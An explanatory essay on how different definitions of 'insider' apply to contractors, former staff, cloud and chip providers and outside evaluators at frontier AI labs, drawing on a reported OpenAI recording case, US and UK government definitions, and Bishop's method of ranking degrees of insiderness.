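# Where insider status ends for contractors, former employees, partners and service providers

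## What the label "insider" decides, and the people it is hard to apply to

In security, an insider is someone an organization counts as one of its own when it plans its defenses. The standard example is an employee with keys and passwords. Locks and firewalls do little against such employees because the organization has already given them access. *Insider Threats 101* (2024), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider threat as the potential for an insider to use "authorized access or special understanding" of an organization to harm it. The definition covers deliberate, careless and accidental harm.

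A salaried employee with a working login is an insider on almost any definition. Government programs, criminal laws and company policies differ on which people with a looser or past connection also count, such as a contractor who comes through an agency, an engineer who quit last week, the staff of a partner company, or a technician who looks after rented computers.

Where insider status ends matters a good deal to frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of a lab's value is in its model weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how a model behaves. Weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware, without paying for the training and without the developer's controls. Yet a lab cannot do all its work itself. It rents computers from cloud companies, buys chips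 that other firms design, sends data to contractors and invites outside experts to test models before release. Most of the people who do this work have another employer.

### The OpenAI recording case

On October 9, 2026, US federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the device was found on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI used its own models to work out where it came from, reported the matter to the FBI and added a camera to the room. The FBI says the camera then recorded Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television.

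Alfozan had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Wall Street Journal, says he was fired, arrested and charged on the same day and pleaded not guilty on November 6. Later that month a magistrate judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports both sides' arguments. The defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence to show that he was stealing trade secrets or to support "speculation" that he was an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defense was assuming, without support, that their investigation was complete.

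This is one of the easiest cases to classify, because the engineer was an employee when the recorder was placed. It differs from the typical case of an employee misusing authorized access, though, because the complaint says he had no authority to access the conference room. Only executives and their assistants could reserve it, according to court documents reported by Gioino (2026) in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*.

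Authorized access is access permitted by the owner of a system, a building or a piece of information. Practical access is the ability to reach something, whether or not the owner has permitted it. Alfozan's job gave him authorized access to an internal AI tool for staff. According to the court documents, about six weeks before the recorder was placed, he asked that tool which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners would usually meet. If the allegations are right, he had only practical access to the room where the recorder was placed.

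Permission can also extend much further than a job requires. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the weights. Conversely, people with strong ties to a company can lack access. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to Financial Times reporting recounted in Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026).

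### What hangs on the label

An organization that regards someone as an insider usually includes that person in its insider program, which is the staff, rules and monitoring it uses to manage risk from its own people. CISA's web page *Insider Threat* divides this work into defining the threat, detecting and identifying it, assessing it, and managing it. Day to day, that means limiting what each person can access and watching for concerning behavior.

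Some checks happen before a person becomes an insider. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and in its filing with the US securities regulator it warned of applicants who seek jobs under false identities. Constantin notes that Anthropic also raised the possibility, in the same filing, that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Vetting at hiring cannot catch that, so a lab has to keep monitoring staff after they join.

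A lab can monitor people far more easily when they use its own systems. Prosecutors can quote Alfozan's questions about meeting rooms because he put them to a tool inside OpenAI. A technician employed by a cloud company would leave most such traces with that company, and the lab might never see them. It is unclear how much the traces helped in Alfozan's case, because OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about whether his prompts alerted the company before it discovered the recorder.

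The label also affects who investigates. In January 2026 CISA published guidance on insider threat teams. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*, an account by the law firm Covington, lists the recommended members: human resources, lawyers, information security, physical security and operations, with police or mental health professionals from outside when a case needs them. CISA expanded its wider guide in September. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the new material covers visitor screening and involuntary separations, which suggests that the program includes people who have barely entered an organization and people who are leaving it.

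A team of that kind works well when the suspect is an employee. Human resources has a file on the person and a manager to call, and the company can dismiss the person the same day. OpenAI's security staff searched a bag that Alfozan had left in a printer room and removed a second recording board. If the suspect works for a vendor, the lab's contract is with the vendor, so the lab may have to ask the vendor to question or suspend the person. If an intruder has no tie to the lab, the staff who respond to break-ins handle the case, and then the police do.

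Statistics on insider risk also depend on who is counted as an insider. CISA's fact sheet cites a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, that put the average cost of insider risk in 2023 at $16.2 million per organization, with an average of 86 days to identify and contain an incident. If a thief who uses a former employee's old password is counted as an outsider, the insider total falls. The OpenAI case belongs in any count of insider incidents, but perhaps not in a count of stolen data. Gioino reports that nobody could recover or decrypt the files on the memory card, and that it is still unknown whether the device captured a conversation.

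The insider label has limited legal importance for this defendant. He faces one charge, under the federal Wiretap Act, of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. A burglar who had planted the same recorder could face the same charge. In computer crime cases, however, the outcome can depend on whether the person had authorization and when it ended.

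Finally, the label affects security commitments, in which AI developers publicly state which attackers they undertake to resist. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that the company invests in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. These categories overlap, since a government can recruit an employee. But if a developer promises to withstand criminal gangs and excludes its own insiders from the promise, anyone it counts as an insider could steal the model weights without the promise being broken. A broad definition of "insider" therefore brings more people under vetting and monitoring, but it can also reduce what the developer has undertaken to prevent. A lab that calls its cloud host's technicians insiders may be taking on a duty to watch them or excusing itself in advance for what they do, depending on which document uses the word.

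### Four questions that separate the definitions

Definitions of "insider" differ in the tie they require between a person and the organization. The narrowest require employment. Broader ones add people who work under contract, or the staff of any organization that has signed an agreement, and the broadest require no tie. The U.S. Department of Commerce defines an insider as a person "within a group or organization", which clearly covers employees, but it is unclear whether it covers a vendor's tester who logs in every morning. A definition that rests mainly on a tie to the organization is affiliation-based.

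An access-based definition classifies people by what they are able or permitted to reach, regardless of who employs them. The National Insider Threat Task Force, a US government body, counts anyone with authorized access to an organization's resources as an insider, according to an older federal page, *Insider Threat Mitigation*. Whether someone qualifies can then depend on which resource is meant. Alfozan, for example, had permission to use the internal tool but not to enter the conference room. Read literally, a definition based on authorized access also excludes people who have no permission but could get in anyway.

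A person can do harm with what they remember about an organization, such as where it keeps its sensitive files or which alarms nobody answers. A knowledge clause is wording that counts people as insiders for what they know. Covington describes insiders as people with "institutional knowledge and current or prior authorized access", which, read literally, requires both knowledge and access. If the first "and" were "or", knowledge alone would be enough, and the definition could include a spouse or a journalist who had never entered the building.

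Definitions differ on whether past status counts. Covington's wording, "current or prior", covers it, while the Task Force's definition mentions only access that a person has. If past status counts, someone still has to decide for how long. Alfozan worked at Meta before he joined OpenAI, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026). With no time limit, he would have been an insider at two AI developers at once.

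Until October 9, the answers hardly mattered in his case because he had a current tie to OpenAI, considerable authorized access, and inside knowledge of the company. After OpenAI dismissed him, he had only his knowledge and his history with the company.

### Eight test people

The eight people below are invented. All of them deal with the same imaginary frontier lab, and none has done anything wrong. One is a staff engineer, included for comparison. Each of the other seven is hard to classify as an insider or outsider for a different reason.

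1. The staff engineer works for the lab and has permission to read the weights of its newest model, which the job requires most weeks.
2. The vendor's tester tries out unreleased models. A staffing vendor pays the salary, while the lab sets the tasks and issues the login.
3. The engineer who resigned yesterday has handed in a badge and a laptop, but nobody has closed the account, and it still opens everything it opened last week. Whether the lab has withdrawn its permission simply by accepting the resignation is part of the difficulty.
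4. The researcher who left six months ago has no account, device or key. What this person does have is a memory of how the lab trains its models, which experiments failed and which colleagues can approve an exception to the rules.
5. The outsourced data worker writes and grades sample answers that the lab uses in training, through a contracting firm and often from another country. The work never comes near the weights, though a run of similar tasks may give away what the next model is for.
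6. The cloud host's technician replaces failed drives and servers in the data center where the weights sit. The lab does not know this person's name. The technician may handle the machines and may not read what is on them.
7. The chip maker's support engineer helps when the lab's processors misbehave, reads the diagnostic files that the lab sends over, and understands the chips' built-in software better than anyone at the lab. The contact may last an afternoon.
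8. The outside safety evaluator belongs to an independent organization that examines models for dangerous abilities before release. Under an agreement, the lab gives the evaluator deeper access than any customer gets. The evaluator's job includes reporting results that the lab would rather not hear.

Some of these people differ in only one respect. The staff engineer and the engineer who resigned yesterday can reach the same files, but only the first still has the job. If the lab closes the forgotten account and six months pass, the resigned engineer is in the same position as the departed researcher, with only knowledge left. The vendor's tester and the safety evaluator might use the same unreleased model with the same kind of login. The tester works under the lab's direction, but the evaluator does not, because an evaluator directed by the lab would be of little use.

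The technician can pull out the drive despite having no permission to read any of the lab's material, whereas the data worker has permission to see a little of that material but can do nothing to the weights.

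## Access or affiliation: two ways of defining an insider

Most published definitions of an insider depend on authorized access. They include the data worker more readily than the technician, though the technician could do far more damage. Other definitions depend on a tie such as employment or a contract. Definitions also differ in how they treat past access and knowledge, and changing two or three words can change whether several of the eight test people count as insiders.

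### The wordings

The glossary entry *insider*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the plainest access-based wording. It covers "any person with authorized access to any organizational resource", including personnel, facilities, information, equipment, networks and systems. NIST uses this definition in its main catalogue of security controls, and it closely matches the National Insider Threat Task Force's. Neither the person's employer nor the importance of the resource matters, so the definition, read literally, includes a visitor whom the lab admits to its lobby. It refers to present access, so it leaves out anyone whose permission has ended.

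The same entry contains a much narrower definition from RFC 4949, a glossary of internet security terms. It defines an insider as an entity "inside the security perimeter" that is authorized to use a system but uses it in a way not approved by those who gave the authorization. None of the eight test people fits, not even the staff engineer, because none has misused anything. An organization could use this definition to describe an attack, but not to decide whom to vet beforehand. The perimeter is also hard to apply to a lab that rents its computers, because the lab's weights sit inside the cloud host's perimeter, where the technician works.

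Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) gave up a definition of this kind in May 2023. Until then it had counted as insiders only people who exploited, or intended to exploit, their legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. Its new definition covers any person who "has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of" an organization's resources. NPSA explained that careless staff also cause harm, and that a literature review had found that most definitions concern access rather than exploitation. It also said the old wording blurred the distinction between everyone an organization has let in and the few who become dangerous. NPSA now calls the first group insiders and keeps "insider threat" for those who intend to cause harm or are likely to.

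US defense policy has also expanded to cover past access. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 5205.16* (2014) applied to contractors and other outside entities that had authorized access "as required by their contract or agreement". A year later, a committee of the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), which brings together officials and contractors, concluded that most existing definitions left out some aspect of the threat. INSA (2015) proposed covering anyone who "has, or once had, authorized access" and then does harm, knowingly or not. The Department of Defense's *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024), which replaced the older directive, uses the same phrase in its applicability clause. The clause mentions no contract and sets no time limit, so it covers someone who left a Pentagon job in 1990.

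CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* includes knowledge as well as access, counting everyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organization's resources. The law firm Covington's paraphrase in Inside Privacy omitted the "or" between access and knowledge. CISA's wording is ambiguous. If "authorized" applies only to "access", then anyone who knows enough about a lab is an insider, including a rival's analyst who worked it out from public sources. If it also applies to "knowledge", the lab must have let the person learn it. CISA's examples support both readings. One is a person who knows an organization's pricing, costs and weaknesses, with no mention of permission, while another is a person "entrusted with future plans". NPSA's wording has the same ambiguity.

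CISA's definition used to be narrower. Its web page *Insider Threat Mitigation*, as archived in January 2021, still gave the Task Force's present-tense definition. The revised guide of September 2026 seems not to have changed who counts as an insider. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* lists new material on subjects such as remote work and AI, but no such change.

American companies that do classified work follow a federal rule with more exact terms. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions*, "access" means "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". The rule defines permission separately, through the term "authorized person", which means someone who has passed an eligibility check, signed a nondisclosure agreement and needs the information for the job. Affiliation is part of the definition of "cleared employees",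 who work for a contractor, a subcontractor or a similar body and have passed the eligibility check or are going through it. A subcontractor's employees therefore count on the same terms as the main contractor's own. "Contractor" in this rule always refers to a company rather than an individual.

CERT, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, used to begin its definition with a list of ties: a "current or former employee, contractor, or business partner". The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) instead refers to "an individual who has or had authorized access to an organization's assets". According to the guide, the update was meant to cover unintentional harm and workplace violence, so removing the list of ties seems not to have been its main purpose. VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents, still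 sorts the people responsible by affiliation, as internal, partner or external actors, so a vendor's employee doesn't have to be recorded as either an insider or an outsider.

Academic definitions tend to emphasize trust. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) collects more than a dozen. A 2004 report from RAND, a US research institute, describes an insider as "an already trusted person with access to sensitive information and information systems". A 2008 workshop at Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany, settled on a person "legitimately empowered with the right to access, represent, or decide about" an organization's assets. "Represent" and "decide" cover people whom the official schemes can miss. A director on the lab's board may have no login and still vote on whether to release a model, and an outside lawyer may sign a contract that gives someone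 else a copy of the model.

The table sets the definitions side by side on the four questions.

| Definition | Is a tie required? | Is access required? | Is knowledge enough? | Does past status count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, main definition | No | Yes, authorized | No | No |
| RFC 4949, as quoted by NIST | Must be inside the security perimeter | Yes, authorized and then misused | No | No |
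| Code of Federal Regulations, "cleared employees" | Yes, work for a contractor, subcontractor or similar body | Eligibility for classified information, or a pending check | No | No |
| U.S. Department of Commerce | Yes, "within a group or organization" | Yes, permission not mentioned | No | No |
| INSA | No | Yes, authorized, followed by a harmful act | No | Yes |
| Department of Defense, 2024 | No | Yes, authorized | No | Yes |
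| CERT National Insider Threat Center, 2018 | No | Yes, authorized | No | Yes |
| CISA | No | Only if the person lacks knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| NPSA, 2023 | No | Only if the person lacks knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| RAND, 2004 | Must be "already trusted" | Yes, to sensitive information and systems | No | No |
| Dagstuhl, 2008 | Must hold a right over an asset | A right to represent or decide also qualifies | No | Unclear |

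### The eight people under three definitions

Commerce's definition of an insider requires a place within the organization as well as access. NIST's requires only current permission, and CISA's accepts past permission or knowledge.

| Test person | Commerce | NIST | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vendor's tester | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer who resigned yesterday | No | Depends on when permission ended | Yes |
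| Researcher who left six months ago | No | No | Yes |
| Outsourced data worker | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud host's technician | No | Unclear | Probably |
| Chip maker's support engineer | No | Yes, while the job lasts | Yes |
| Outside safety evaluator | No | Yes | Yes |

The staff engineer is the only person all three definitions agree is an insider. Commerce's definition might also cover the vendor's tester, who takes daily instructions from the lab, but it excludes nearly everyone else.

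Under NIST's definition, an engineer who resigned yesterday is still an insider only if the lab's permission continued after the job ended. Someone has to decide whether accepting a resignation withdraws that permission automatically, and criminal law has its own rules on this. CISA's definition includes people who "had" authorized access, so the engineer counts either way. Under Commerce's definition, the engineer is already an outsider, which is awkward if their account still opens the model weights the next morning.

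The knowledge clause isn't needed to count the researcher who left six months ago as an insider, because the Defense Department's and CERT's definitions would already cover someone who once had authorized access. The clause matters more for people who never had permission. The technician has never had authorized access to the weights, but knows which racks hold the lab's machines and when the night shift changes. CISA's examples of insiders include a repair person with a badge, which resembles the technician's case, except that the cloud host issued the technician's badge rather than the lab.

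Under NIST's wording, the technician's status depends on whether a rented server counts as one of the lab's resources. If it does, the technician has authorized access to the lab's equipment and is an insider. If the server belongs only to the host, the technician may be an insider at the host but an outsider to the lab. The support engineer's status is clearer, because the lab gave permission to read the diagnostic files by sending them. The engineer is therefore an insider for an afternoon under NIST's definition and indefinitely under CISA's.

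### The case for access

The argument for drawing the line by access has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An organization keeps track of insiders in order to prevent harm to its people, property and information.
2. People who are already past the locks and passwords need separate attention.
3. How much harm such a person can do depends on which rooms, files and systems the person can reach, whoever pays the salary.
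4. The organization should therefore decide who is an insider by looking at what each person can reach.

Some evidence supports the second premise. Homoliak and colleagues cite a survey in which insiders caused, or were suspected of causing, 23% of electronic crimes, and 45% of respondents thought insiders did more damage than outsiders. These are impressions, and respondents may have had different ideas of who an insider was. The third premise needs less support from surveys, because the vendor's tester and a salaried colleague with the same login can copy the same material. It is incomplete, though, because a manager with no access to a file can tell someone else to send it. The Dagstuhl definition adds this sort of power.

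The argument's main problem is that it supports a different definition from the ones in use. Its premises concern practical access, meaning what people can reach, while nearly every official definition counts only authorized access. The two differ in exactly the cases that worry a lab, such as the technician who can remove a drive and the resigned engineer whose account still works. Alfozan allegedly had no authority to be in the conference room, but his job and his other permissions made him an insider on most definitions, whereas a technician has no such permissions.

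A lab could delete the word "authorized" and count everyone with practical access. The definition would then include a burglar who finds an unlocked door and any hacker who gets into the network. Homoliak and colleagues report Peter Neumann's view that successful intruders are outsiders unless they have learned enough to be indistinguishable from the insiders they impersonate. Most security teams would want to keep that distinction, because the measures they use to prevent break-ins differ from those they use on staff.

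Some definitions fall between access and affiliation. Alger (2026), in *Security Experts Discuss CISA’s Insider Threat Guide Updates*, quotes Rex Booth, security chief at the software company SailPoint, who counts anyone with "legitimate access or trusted proximity" to an organization's systems, data and processes. "Proximity" suits the technician but does not specify how close someone must be. A 2005 definition by the computer scientist Matt Bishop is more exact, describing an insider as a trusted entity that has been given "the power to violate one or more rules" of a security policy. Permission to handle drives gives the technician the power to break the rule against reading them. The resigned engineer still has a power that the lab granted and has not revoked. A burglar was never given any such power. This seems the best repair to the access test, because it covers people whose permissions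 let them go further than they should but still excludes intruders. However, it requires an insider to be trusted, and the lab cannot really trust a technician whose name it does not know, only the cloud host, which trusts the technician.

Access-based definitions can also be too wide. Every customer who pays to use a lab's model has authorized access to one of its systems, so NIST's wording, read literally, counts them all as insiders. Sara Sinclair and Sean Smith proposed a limit in 2008 that removes most of the problem. They define an insider as someone who may see or change an organization's settings, data or programs in ways that "arbitrary members of the public may not". This excludes ordinary customers but still includes the safety evaluator, who gets deeper access than any customer.

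### The case for affiliation

The argument for defining insiders by affiliation is that the label is useful only if it lets an organization vet, monitor or discipline someone in ways it could not with a stranger, and that these powers come mainly from employment or a contract. On this view, only people with such a tie are worth listing as insiders, because a longer list would include people about whom the organization can do very little.

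The Defense Department's 2024 instruction bases its scope on access, but it also shows how much an insider program depends on being someone's employer. It provides for insider threat staff to receive personnel files, payroll records, requests to do outside work, disciplinary files and suspension records, most of which only an employer has. To reach contractors, the department has to write requirements into their contracts, and the instruction assigns that job to a department official. A unit that notices signs of a threat in someone assigned to it from elsewhere must report those signs to the program of the person's parent organization.

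On this view, the technician is an insider of the cloud host. The host can check references, interview the technician's colleagues and take away the badge, none of which the lab can do. The lab is responsible for choosing a careful host and getting suitable promises in the contract. This division of labor is sensible as long as the host does its part and someone at the lab checks that it does.

The second premise holds better for vetting and discipline than for monitoring. The Defense Department's instruction also provides for recording data from "any user of any DoD network", and that sort of monitoring depends on who uses the network, not on who is employed. A lab can log every query from the vendor's tester or the safety evaluator without employing either, though it cannot easily log the technician's work on the host's systems.

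The best objection to defining insiders by affiliation is that an organization can shorten its list of insiders without making anything safer. Suppose a lab moves its testing team to a staffing vendor, but the same people keep the same desks and logins. If only employees count, the lab now has fewer insiders but just as many people who can copy an unreleased model. A defender of affiliation can answer that contracts count as ties too, and that the lab should have the vendor carry out the same checks. This works for the tester but less well for the technician, who is connected to the lab through the host, and each further subcontractor weakens the lab's control over the person at the end of the chain.

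Former employees are also a problem for the affiliation argument. A lab cannot suspend a researcher who left six months ago, and it has no regular way to watch that person. If people are insiders because the organization can manage them, the researcher stopped being one on the last day of work. Yet CERT's old list of ties included former employees. Including them requires a different reason, either the access they may still have or what they remember, and the second reason needs its own defense.

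Software that acts under its own login is a newer test of the two arguments. Booth also counts machine accounts and AI agents as insiders. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that CISA's revised guide covers AI only as a means of deceiving employees. Most of the definitions in the table refer to a "person" and so exclude software, whereas RFC 4949 and Bishop refer to an "entity". The access argument applies to an AI agent with almost no change, since an agent that can read the weights could leak them. The affiliation argument is much less useful here because an agent has no employment record and no career to lose, although its owner can test it beforehand and shut it off.

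### Definitions that mix the two tests

Many definitions use both tests, and whom they cover depends on how they combine them. Commerce in effect requires a person both to belong to the organization and to have access. Each condition excludes people, which is why Commerce had the shortest list of the three. The federal rule for cleared contractors also requires both, but it defines affiliation so broadly that a subcontractor's staff satisfy that test. A definition that required only one or the other would cover more people, including an employee on long leave with every account closed and an evaluator with deep access but no job at the lab.

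CISA combines the two differently. It defines an insider by access or knowledge, then uses affiliation to distinguish kinds of insider. It sets apart "third-party threats", typically contractors or vendors who are "not formal members" of the organization but have some access to do their work. A lab could use the same arrangement to keep the technician on its list of risks while leaving the background check to the host.

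The page is less consistent about the threat itself, which it defines in two ways. In the general definition, an insider may do harm through "authorized access or understanding". The second definition, which covers CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, mentions only the use of authorized access. Under the second definition, a former employee with no working account can be an insider but cannot pose an insider threat, whatever they remember. NPSA avoids this mismatch because its definition of the threat covers insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to, by any means.

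Some researchers doubt that one definition can work for every organization. In a 2008 paper that Homoliak and colleagues summarize, Predd and colleagues defined an insider as someone with "legitimate access to an organization's computers and networks" and deliberately left "legitimate" undefined. They argued that its meaning depends on each organization's policies and values, and that a contractor, a former employee or a business partner might qualify. This definition gives a lab little help with the technician, because the lab would first have to decide what counts as legitimate. In 2009, Bishop and several colleagues instead replaced the yes-or-no label with degrees of "insiderness", measured separately for each resource.

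## Insider status as a matter of degree

In *The Insider Problem Revisited*, Matt Bishop (2005) observed that research on insiders rarely defines the problem precisely, although different definitions lead to different countermeasures. Over the next five years, he and several colleagues, including Carrie Gates of CA Labs, developed a method for measuring degrees of "insiderness". An organization using it asks which assets a person can reach and how, and how much damage that access would allow.

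*Defining the Insider Threat* (Bishop and Gates, 2008) gives the example of a company worried that printed documents might leave its building. The janitor is an insider with respect to the printouts, while two employees who work from home are not. If the company is worried about its source code instead, the two employees may well be insiders and the janitor an outsider.

### The gap between a rule and what people can do

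Bishop's group built its own definition of an insider around the gap between what people may do and what they can do, using a scheme by Adam Carlson that describes a security policy at four levels. Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2010), in *A Risk Management Approach to the "Insider Threat"*, illustrate it with a company that wants to shut out employees who leave:

- The oracle policy is what the company really intends, which is that anyone who leaves loses all access.
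- The feasible policy is what its staff and systems can carry out. When human resources reports a departure, an administrator disables the person's main account.
- The configured policy is how one particular system does this, by blocking the password and remote login.
- The run-time level is what people can actually do on the system, including through its flaws.

The oracle policy uses quadruples (s, o, a, e), in which a subject s performs an action a on an object o under a condition e, such as a purpose. The lower levels use only (s, o, a), because a computer cannot determine why someone opens a file. For any higher level P_H and lower level P_L, a subject whose rights differ between the two is an insider, and an insider attack is the use of a right that exists in P_L but not in P_H.

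In the paper's example, an employee leaves for a better job and the administrator who should disable her account is ill that day. She is an insider because she still has access that the company intends to remove. The test engineer who resigned yesterday is in the same position, and the lab doesn't have to decide exactly when the engineer's permission ended.

This definition is extremely wide. Anyone allowed to read a file for work could also read it to sell it, and the computer would not stop them, so nearly every user has some right that the oracle policy withholds. Bishop and colleagues accept this, and say that most people who meet the definition pose little or no threat. An organization therefore needs a way to rank them.

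### How the ranking works

Bishop, Engle and colleagues, in *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (2008), build the ranking from four definitions:

- A resource pair is an asset together with one way of reaching it, such as (printer, write). The access can be physical, such as carrying the printer out of the building.
- A resource domain is a set of resource pairs.
- An rd-group is a set of resource domains, which can bring together everything an attacker would need.
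- A user group is everyone whose own access includes the whole of an rd-group. If P(s) is everything that person s can reach, the user group for an rd-group d is the set of all s for which d ⊆ P(s).

The 2010 chapter uses the theft of a chief executive's email as an example. A thief has to read the email and carry away a copy, so one rd-group contains (CEO email, read), (printer, write) and (printer, physical). All four of the company's system administrators can use the printers, but only the two senior ones can read the email. The user group therefore consists of those two and anyone who can get into their accounts.

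The method has four steps:

1. Senior executives and security staff decide together which assets matter and how much each is worth.
2. They list everyone with access, including contractors, outsourced staff, cleaners and visitors. They then add people who can reach an asset through someone already on the list, and continue in the same way from the new names.
3. They match people to assets, by asking what each person can do, who can reach each asset, or both.
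4. They estimate the cost of a compromise for each combination of user group and rd-group.

The last step is a function c: U × D → Rⁿ, where U is the set of user groups, D is the set of rd-groups, and the output is n numbers, one for each kind of cost. A single kind of cost puts every group in one ranking, but with several kinds, one group may be worse on one and better on another, and management has to choose between them.

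An organization can use the result to reduce the damage from an attack or to reduce the number of people who could carry one out. The 2010 chapter recommends reducing the number of people for medical records, which either leak or don't. Model weights are similar, since a thief with a complete copy has everything.

The 2008 paper uses the example of an invented company that writes software for property records and fears that someone will secretly alter the code. It scores people from 0 to 100. A system administrator who can reach the backups and the servers scores 75, and the company's president, who can reach only the backups, scores 70. A developer in Moscow scores 60 for access to the servers and a workstation at home. The developer's spouse, who has no job at the company but can use the same computer, also scores 60, which is higher than the 50 for the company's own janitor, who sweeps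 the machine room. The paper describes its cost function as unrealistic because it ignores attacks that need several resources, what the attacker does with each resource, and harm to the company's reputation.

### The eight test people, ranked

The same method works for the imaginary AI lab. Suppose the lab lists three resource pairs: (weights, read unencrypted), (unreleased model, query) and (server room, enter). It worries about theft of the weights, physical damage to the servers, and an early leak of what the new model can do. The scores below are invented, and the table places each person according to all the listed access they have.

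| Group | Access | Test people | Theft of weights | Damage to servers | Leak of model's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read the weights and query the model | Staff engineer; engineer who resigned yesterday | 90 | 0 | 70 |
| B | Enter the server room | Cloud host's technician | 40 | 90 | 0 |
| C | Query the model | Vendor's tester; outside safety evaluator | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| D | None of the three | Researcher who left six months ago; outsourced data worker; chip maker's support engineer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

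The technician gets only 40 for theft on the assumption that the files on a stolen drive would be encrypted. The tester and the evaluator get 10 because a large collection of the model's answers could help someone train another model to imitate it.

Group A ranks above group C because it scores at least as high in every column. Groups A and B can't be ranked this way, since each scores higher than the other in some column. If the lab cares most about theft, the ranking is A, B, C, D. If it cares most about keeping its servers running, the technician comes first and everyone else, including the staff engineer, ties at zero. With respect to the model's abilities, the staff engineer is the most important insider and the technician is not an insider at all.

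The three people in group D score zero because the lab listed few assets, and their scores don't mean they are harmless. If the lab adds (training answers, write), the data worker gets a high score, because bad answers could spoil the next model. Bishop and colleagues treat knowledge as a form of access, so adding a pair such as (training methods, know) would rank the departed researcher equally with a current colleague who remembers as much. The support engineer would score above zero once the lab listed its diagnostic files.

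In the OpenAI recording case, the relevant pair is (conference room, enter). If the allegations are right, Alfozan belongs in that pair's user group along with the executives, even though he had no permission to be there.

### Contractors, provider staff and intruders

The ranking needs no special rules for people with another employer. *Case Studies of an Insider Framework* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2009) considers a company that keeps its customer records with Salesforce, an online service for sales teams. The company's sales staff and Salesforce's system administrators belong in the same group because both can access the records. Likewise, a lab's testers would stay in the same group if a staffing vendor became their employer.

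The groups can also include intruders. In one of the case studies, a criminal who tricks a bank customer into revealing a password counts as an insider with respect to that account. The 2010 chapter argues that the defenses are the same for an insider and an outsider with equal access. That is true of encryption and logging, but much less so of vetting and discipline. A lab can ask a vendor or a cloud host to vet its own staff, but there is nobody it can ask to vet a criminal with a stolen password. A lab can use the ranking to see where it is exposed, but it still has to know who employs each person before it can decide what to do.

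### Mapping who can reach what

All of this depends on an accurate list of people and their access, which is hard to produce. Bishop and colleagues concede that identifying every potential user is infeasible in most realistic situations, because it would mean prying into the lives of employees, cleaners and their families. They cite San Diego County's June 2006 election. Some supervisors of poll workers took electronic voting machines home before the election, in some cases for more than a week, and anyone in those homes could have reached the machines.

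The paper's partial remedy is to use known users as proxies for unknown ones. A lab can't name the criminal who might steal a staff engineer's password, but it can estimate the damage from what the engineer could do. This helps with stolen accounts, but not with a way in that the lab has forgotten.

*AZALIA* (Bishop, Gates and colleagues, 2009) proposes software that would draw much of the map automatically from login systems and log files. The software would cover only access that leaves a computer record, so it would omit a room that opens with an ordinary key, even though the method itself can include one. For the imaginary lab, the log of who entered the server room would exist, but the cloud host would hold it. The software would also need a figure for each asset's worth to the business, and the paper leaves open how it could work that out. Someone has to choose the numbers, so a technician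 who scores 40 for theft at one lab might score 70 at another with the same equipment.

### Damage and likelihood

The scores measure how much harm a person could do, not how likely they are to do it. The staff engineer and the engineer who resigned yesterday both get 90 for theft, even if one is content and the other left angry.

*AZALIA* was the group's attempt to add likelihood. In its example, system administrators Alice and Charlie can access executives' email and financial records, while administrators Bob and Eve cannot. Alice and Charlie rank first by access alone. Then Bob, who resents being trusted less than a junior colleague, starts arriving late, works fewer evenings and complains in emails to Eve. The proposed software detects these changes, gives him a high threat value and moves him to the top of the ranking. Bishop and colleagues give no formula for weighing Bob's anger against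 his lack of access to the most valuable files, so it is hard to judge whether he belongs at the top. They describe a design but report no trial of it.

The evidence for such warning signs was also thin. According to the 2010 chapter, human resources experts agreed only moderately when they rated combinations of twelve signs, such as disgruntlement and disregard for authority. The chapter also reports that no study had compared how common the traits linked to insider crime are among employees in general. If many harmless employees are disgruntled, a system that flags disgruntlement will mostly flag harmless people.

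Affiliation also matters again when a lab estimates likelihood. The signs come largely from personnel files, attendance records and work email, and *AZALIA* says they are most useful for people whom the organization can recognize and track. A lab may notice that its staff engineer has become bitter, but it would probably never hear that the technician had. Its estimates of likelihood would therefore be worst for the outside staff whom the access ranking handles well.

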